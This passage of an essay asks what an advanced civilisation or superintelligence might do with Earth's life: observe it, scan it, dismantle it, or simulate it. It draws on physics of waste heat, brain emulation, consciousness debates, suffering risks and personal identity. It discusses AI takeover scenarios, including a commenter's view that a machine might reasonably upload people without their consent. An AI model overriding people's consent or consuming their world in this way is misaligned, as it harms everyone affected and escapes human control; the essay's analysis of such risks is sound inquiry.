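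A civilisation that wants general knowledge would watch the planet at first, because it needs living organisms to find the faults in its models, but it would hardly bother if it had already studied a hundred similar biospheres. Once its models worked, it would probably scan the planet and leave it alone until it had another use for the matter. Having scanned the planet, it would then use the matter, as Alexander predicted of a maximally curious machine, unless it expected questions that no scan could answer. It would skip the record only if it had nothing left to learn, because a library of genomes takes up so little space. It might also ignore the planet if it had another biosphere closer to home, because it could learn the same general laws there.

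A civilisation that wants to know this planet's actual future has to keep watching, because chaos limits its forecasts. It could stop once it had answered a specific question, such as whether the inhabitants will ever build starships. A scan would give its forecasts a better starting point, but could replace watching only if forecasts could be perfect. Using the planet's matter, even after recording what was there, would destroy the future the civilisation wanted to see, so it would do this only if it feared the inhabitants. Ignoring the planet would teach it nothing, although it might watch from far away if a nearby probe could alter events. This civilisation is the safest of the four for the biosphere, but less good for the animals, since it would not stop a famine.

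The civilisation that cares slightly is the hardest to predict, because it might care about individual animals, species or wild nature. It would watch the planet, and perhaps protect it, if it valued the animals' present lives, but not if it decided those lives were mostly painful. Scanning the planet would give it a backup in case an asteroid hit, as long as the scan did no harm. If it thought a copied animal was as good as the original, it could copy the animals, use the planet's matter and still believe it had been kind. Greenblatt ranks copies as the form of sparing that takes the fewest resources. The civilisation would destroy the planet without a record only if rivals left it no time to make one. If it expected its help to make things worse, it would stay away.

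The civilisation that wants none of these would watch the planet only if its inhabitants might become dangerous. It would scan the planet only to sell the scan, and would leave the planet intact afterwards only if the buyer paid for that too. If it was expanding through the planet's star system, it would use the matter there, making a record first only if it expected to find a buyer. It would ignore the planet only if it stayed at home or could get everything it needed elsewhere.

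### Why an uninteresting planet may not be ignored

A civilisation that has no interest in a planet's life but arrives for other reasons can still kill that life by accident, most simply by heating the planet.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how much an industry would warm the planet it stands on. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If they release Q watts per square metre of the planet's surface, the temperature rises by

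ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the temperature before the industry began, S the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere and A the fraction of it that the planet reflects. For the Earth these are about 288 K, 1,360 watts per square metre and 0.3. The fourth root appears because a warmer planet radiates heat much faster, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

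Balbi and Lingam take three dangerous levels of warming from earlier research, and their formula gives the power use at which an industry on the Earth's surface would cause each one. A rapid rise of about 6 K might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, and would occur at about 1 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times humanity's present energy use. A rise of 12 K could make large areas uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people, and would occur at about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 1,000 times present use. With a rise of about 42 K, the planet could enter a moist greenhouse state and lose much of its water. That would occur at about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 4,300 times present use.

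Balbi and Lingam expect a planet to become uninhabitable within about a thousand years if energy use grows by 1% a year. Machines that started from humanity's present energy use and doubled their industry every year would reach the first danger point in nine years and the last in a little over twelve.

Solar power would heat the planet less, because it adds heat only from light that the ground would otherwise have reflected. Covering the whole Earth with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 K, but even without that warming, the plants underneath would die from lack of light.

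Even a civilisation that admired insects could kill them with the heat from its computers. Simulating all the Earth's insects as networks of neurons takes at least 6 × 10⁸ watts, so a computer on the ground could run about 17 million copies of the simulation before it warmed the planet by 6 K. The civilisation would do better to put the computer in space.

Moving the industry into space does not remove the problem. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that a sphere of solar panels would have to lie beyond the Earth's orbit to stay cool enough to work well and let life on Earth persist. Even there, it would warm the planet. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* puts the rise for a complete sphere at 140 K, more than three times what would start a moist greenhouse. That headline is stronger than Peters's own summary, which says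 that the planet would need a system to control its temperature. Peters also describes a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 K. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

A civilisation able to build such things could also cool a planet or aim its waste heat elsewhere, but it would need a reason to. While it is curious about the planet and still studying it, it has one, and it will keep its industry from spoiling the data. Once a scan has satisfied that curiosity, it has no scientific reason to protect the original, and its machines are already there. Mild interest can therefore be more dangerous to a planet than none, because a civilisation with no interest might never have come.

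### A biosphere scanned and then used

Suppose a civilisation that wants only general knowledge finds a planet like ours, with people on it, and plans to take it apart in a century.

The civilisation begins by taking samples. Scooping up soil and seawater kills the microbes in the scoop, but the rest soon multiply and replace them. The machines catch some animals, follow others, and record the activity of living brains while they still can. They can learn much about people from libraries, hospital records and telephone networks before touching anyone.

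The next step is scanning the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that today's images of sliced brains show the synapses but very little of the molecular detail, such as receptor types, that helps determine how strongly each synapse acts. A newer method swells the tissue until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and it keeps molecular labels in place. Advanced machines might find a way to scan a living brain without harming it, but if they are going to destroy the planet anyway, they have little reason to make the effort.

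They also have little reason to scan everything. Scanning a few thousand cells of each kind of microbe and a few thousand animals of each species would answer most general questions. The remaining animals would die, unrecorded, when the machines dismantled the planet. They might scan a larger share of people, because each person knows things that nobody else does. The record of a "scanned" planet could therefore include nearly every person, but only a tiny fraction of the animals and almost none of the individual microbes.

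Storage limits would not force this choice. At 2.4 zettabytes per brain, images of eight billion human brains would take about 1.5 × 10³² bits. If the machines could store one bit in each carbon atom, the archive would weigh about 3,000 tonnes. If each insect has as many synapses as a fruit fly and each synapse takes 100 bits, a record of the wiring of all 10¹⁹ insects would weigh less than a tonne, though catching and slicing the insects would be harder than storing the data.

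After that, the record may sit unused for long periods. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions exotic scenarios in which a machine occasionally runs emulations of people in a controlled setting. Each run could start from the moment of the scan, so the same person might wake up thousands of times without remembering earlier runs. Microbes would mostly be represented as numbers, such as how fast soil gives off carbon dioxide, while animals might be represented as networks of neurons. The machines would probably simulate people in the most detail, since what people do depends on what they remember.

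The machines can erase a simulation when it ends. *AI Needs Us?* quotes Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which advanced minds face what they call the simming problem. To get useful answers about a society, they sometimes have to simulate its members in such detail that the simulated people hope and suffer as real people do, and turning the simulation off then amounts to genocide.

The machines could instead save everyone with very little energy. If the final state of each simulated person took as much memory as the brain images above, blanking enough memory for all eight billion at 300 K would take at least 4 × 10¹¹ joules, which a large power station produces in about seven minutes. So the machines would erase people only because they saw no reason to keep them. If a reversible computer retraced its steps, it would take its inhabitants back through their whole simulated lives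 to the moment of the scan. Nobody knows whether they would feel anything during the reversal.

### Whether a simulated organism can feel

Simulating life could also cause harm, because the civilisation may kill the originals to make the copies, and the copies may be able to suffer.

Computational functionalists think they could, because on their view experience depends on the computations a system performs, whatever the system is made of. The neuroscientist Anil Seth explains and then criticises the best-known argument for this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Imagine that a surgeon replaces someone's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person behaves as before. It seems unlikely that one replacement could end their consciousness, and it is hard to believe that consciousness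 fades away while they keep talking normally about what they see. So the silicon brain is probably conscious too.

The philosopher Ned Block objects that this argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on living cells, it would change as the cells were replaced, and the person might not notice. Others doubt that silicon parts could do everything neurons do. Rosa Cao points to nitric oxide, a signalling gas that passes through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Seth adds that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful chemicals, which ties their signals to their metabolism. He concludes that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He thinks AI is unlikely to be conscious on its present course, but more likely to be as it comes to resemble a brain or a living thing.

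These objections are strong against silicon implants and today's chatbots, but weaker against a molecular-level simulation, which would include the nitric oxide, the harmful chemicals and the metabolism. The question then is whether simulated chemistry is enough.

The usual argument against consciousness in a simulation is that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. A commenter on the online essay *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. These examples show that simulation reproduces some things and not others, but they don't show whether it reproduces a mind. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) leaves open whether consciousness lies in molecules and biochemistry. If it does, digital computers fail to produce it for the same reason that simulated chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, fail to photosynthesise.

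In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that no computation can be conscious, because a computation is only a description. Someone who already has experiences must decide which voltages count as a 1 and which as a 0. On this view, if an artificial system were ever conscious, the cause would be its physical makeup, not its program.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept that a description imposed from outside cannot make anything conscious. They distinguish such descriptions from the structure a machine really has, which an experimenter could find by disturbing one internal state and seeing what else changes. If consciousness depends on that structure, a simulation with the right structure is conscious, however anyone describes it. Kanai and Ma do not claim that present computers have the right structure. But they seem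 to have the better answer to Lerchner, since the voltages in a running computer affect one another whether or not anyone reads them.

By their test, a model that stores only the number of herring is very unlikely to contain any herring that feels anything, because no part of it corresponds to one herring's brain. A model of each herring's neurons might have the relevant structure. A lookup table that listed the right response to every possible input would behave just like the herring, but without the internal mechanisms. The machines could therefore reduce the risk of causing pain, and save energy, by looking up stored results.

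Biologists and philosophers are far from agreeing on whether computers could be conscious. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel complains that people who think consciousness needs biology do not always say which property computers lack, or why it matters. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which Seth co-wrote, describes a dilemma that Schwitzgebel posed for AI. Some systems may deserve full moral consideration if generous theories of consciousness are right, but giving it to them would waste resources and might do harm if strict theories are right. A civilisation deciding whether to simulate the Earth in detail would face the same dilemma over trillions of simulated animals, unless it knew which theories were right.

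### Many runs and wild animals

If simulated animals can feel, repeating a simulation repeats their suffering. To learn how often something happens in a century, a civilisation might simulate that century 10,000 times, which adds up to a million years of animal lives. Philosophers disagree about whether two identical runs contain twice as much experience as one, but this hardly matters here because the civilisation would start each run slightly differently to get different results.

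Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects a superintelligence to have reasons for running such simulations whatever its values are. It could simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what aliens it might meet. Even a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips would do science, and some of its experiments might use creatures that can suffer. Tomasik points out that the life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so computers could contain far more minds than nature does. If insects feel anything, the earlier estimate of the power needed to simulate them implies that a civilisation could multiply their suffering 300 million times without collecting more light than the Earth does now.

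Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) calls the possibility of severe suffering on this scale a suffering risk. As the title suggests, a superintelligence might also prevent it. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* notes that testing something in a simulation could cause less suffering than testing it in the real world, and could let the participants give consent. It also suggests that people who design research simulations tend to underestimate how others could misuse them. Replacing one cruel experiment on real animals with one simulated experiment would probably be an improvement, but replacing it with ten thousand might not be.

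Some writers think that making even one faithful copy of wild nature would be wrong. Tomasik (2015) argues in *The importance of wild-animal suffering* that suffering plausibly outweighs happiness in nature because many animals have tens or hundreds of offspring at a time, most of which die young, often painfully. For example, if a frog lays 2,000 eggs in her life and the number of frogs stays the same, on average only two of her offspring live to breed.

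Tomasik (2014), in an essay on taking wildlife into space and into virtual worlds, compares the people who might do this to God. Theologians have long asked why a good God would create a world with so much cruelty. Anyone who creates an ecosystem, on Mars or in a computer, should have to answer the same question, because someone running a simulation, unlike evolution, can choose what to create. The suffering might not even serve research, since lifelike animals could appear in a virtual world just as scenery.

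Most wild animals almost certainly die young, but it is much less certain that their suffering outweighs their happiness. Many of the 1,998 frogs die as eggs, before they can feel anything, and being eaten may take a few seconds. A frog that survives may live for years, and nobody knows how to weigh its ordinary days against the brief deaths of a thousand others. It is also unclear how much the smallest and most numerous animals feel. Tomasik estimates a chance of about 70% that human expansion into space would increase total suffering, but he leaves happiness out of that estimate.

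The biochemist Michael Mautner takes nearly the opposite view. According to Tomasik's essay, he values cellular, DNA-based life for its own sake and proposes to spread it through the Galaxy. He measures success in kilogram-years, the mass of living things multiplied by how long they last, though he thinks the quality of their lives matters too. A simulated forest contains no DNA and adds nothing to this total, so a civilisation with these values would keep the real one.

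A civilisation that agreed with Tomasik could copy only genomes, or simulate nature too coarsely for anything to feel. It could also remove pain from its simulated animals, but then they would no longer behave like real ones. And if copying nature faithfully is wrong because of the suffering in it, leaving the original alone is hard to defend as well. Tomasik cites David Pearce's idea of "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild aliens, and expects environmentalists to object. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, argue that people who plan for the far future should consider every being that can feel, because indifference to animals could spread wild-animal suffering further. By that standard, a visitor might change the Earth beyond recognition because it cared about the animals there.

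### Whether a copy counts as survival

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person from one day to the next. The replica has all of these, so for Parfit the journey is about as good as ordinary survival. Philosophers known as animalists think a person is a living organism. Since no organism travels to Mars, they conclude that the traveller dies and the replica is a different person with the traveller's memories.

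In another version of Parfit's story, the machine leaves the original alive but with a failing heart, and he talks to his replica a few days before he dies. People on a planet that machines scanned last week and will dismantle next week would be in much the same position. Few would feel safe because the scan existed. A scanner that kills the original immediately prevents the conversation but gives him no better chance of surviving. Parfit accepted that most people would not be reassured by a replica, but he thought they were mistaken.

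Even on Parfit's view, the copy has to be good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match what a brain does, from an emulation, which also has to reproduce the internal causes of what the brain does. The language model trained on a diary would be only a simulation. Researchers do not yet know which biological details an emulation needs.

Uploading also raises the question of consent. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader thinks a machine might reasonably upload people without asking, because it could predict better than they could what they would want after a month's thought. Greenblatt asks about people who do not want to be uploaded and, at least for now, consider it as bad as death. He also sets aside the case of a machine that later simulates humans with no causal link to anyone now living. Such a simulation might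 contain people, but none of us would have survived in it. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an imagined scenario in which copied people in an alien zoo debate whether everyone technically died.

Animals have no opinion about uploading, but psychological continuity makes some sense as a test of whether a whale survives it, because a copied whale might still know its calf and its songs. The test makes much less sense for a shrimp, which has few memories to carry over, and none for a bacterium, which usually ceases to exist as an individual by splitting in two.

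A species could outlive all its present members, as species do every few generations. The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued in the 1970s that a species is a lineage with a beginning and an end, rather than a kind of thing like gold. On their view, frozen embryos could keep the blue whale going, because the whales that grew from them would be descendants of the old ones. Whales with identical genes that happened to evolve on another planet would be a different species. Animals printed from a file are harder to classify, because their genes come from the old population but they have no parents in it. If a species is instead defined by its features, the printed whales would count as blue whales, but simulated ones would still lack flesh and DNA.

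An ecosystem such as a forest can also last for thousands of years after its first trees have died, so new trees do not make it a new forest. But a simulated forest would not take in carbon dioxide or hold soil on a hillside, as a physical copy rebuilt from a scan could. The philosopher Robert Elliot compared such restorations to forged paintings, because part of what people value in wild nature is that nobody made it. Nobody considers northern Europe's forests forgeries, even though much of that forest grew on ground that glaciers had scraped bare, but those trees spread there by themselves, whereas machines would have to place every tree in the rebuilt forest.
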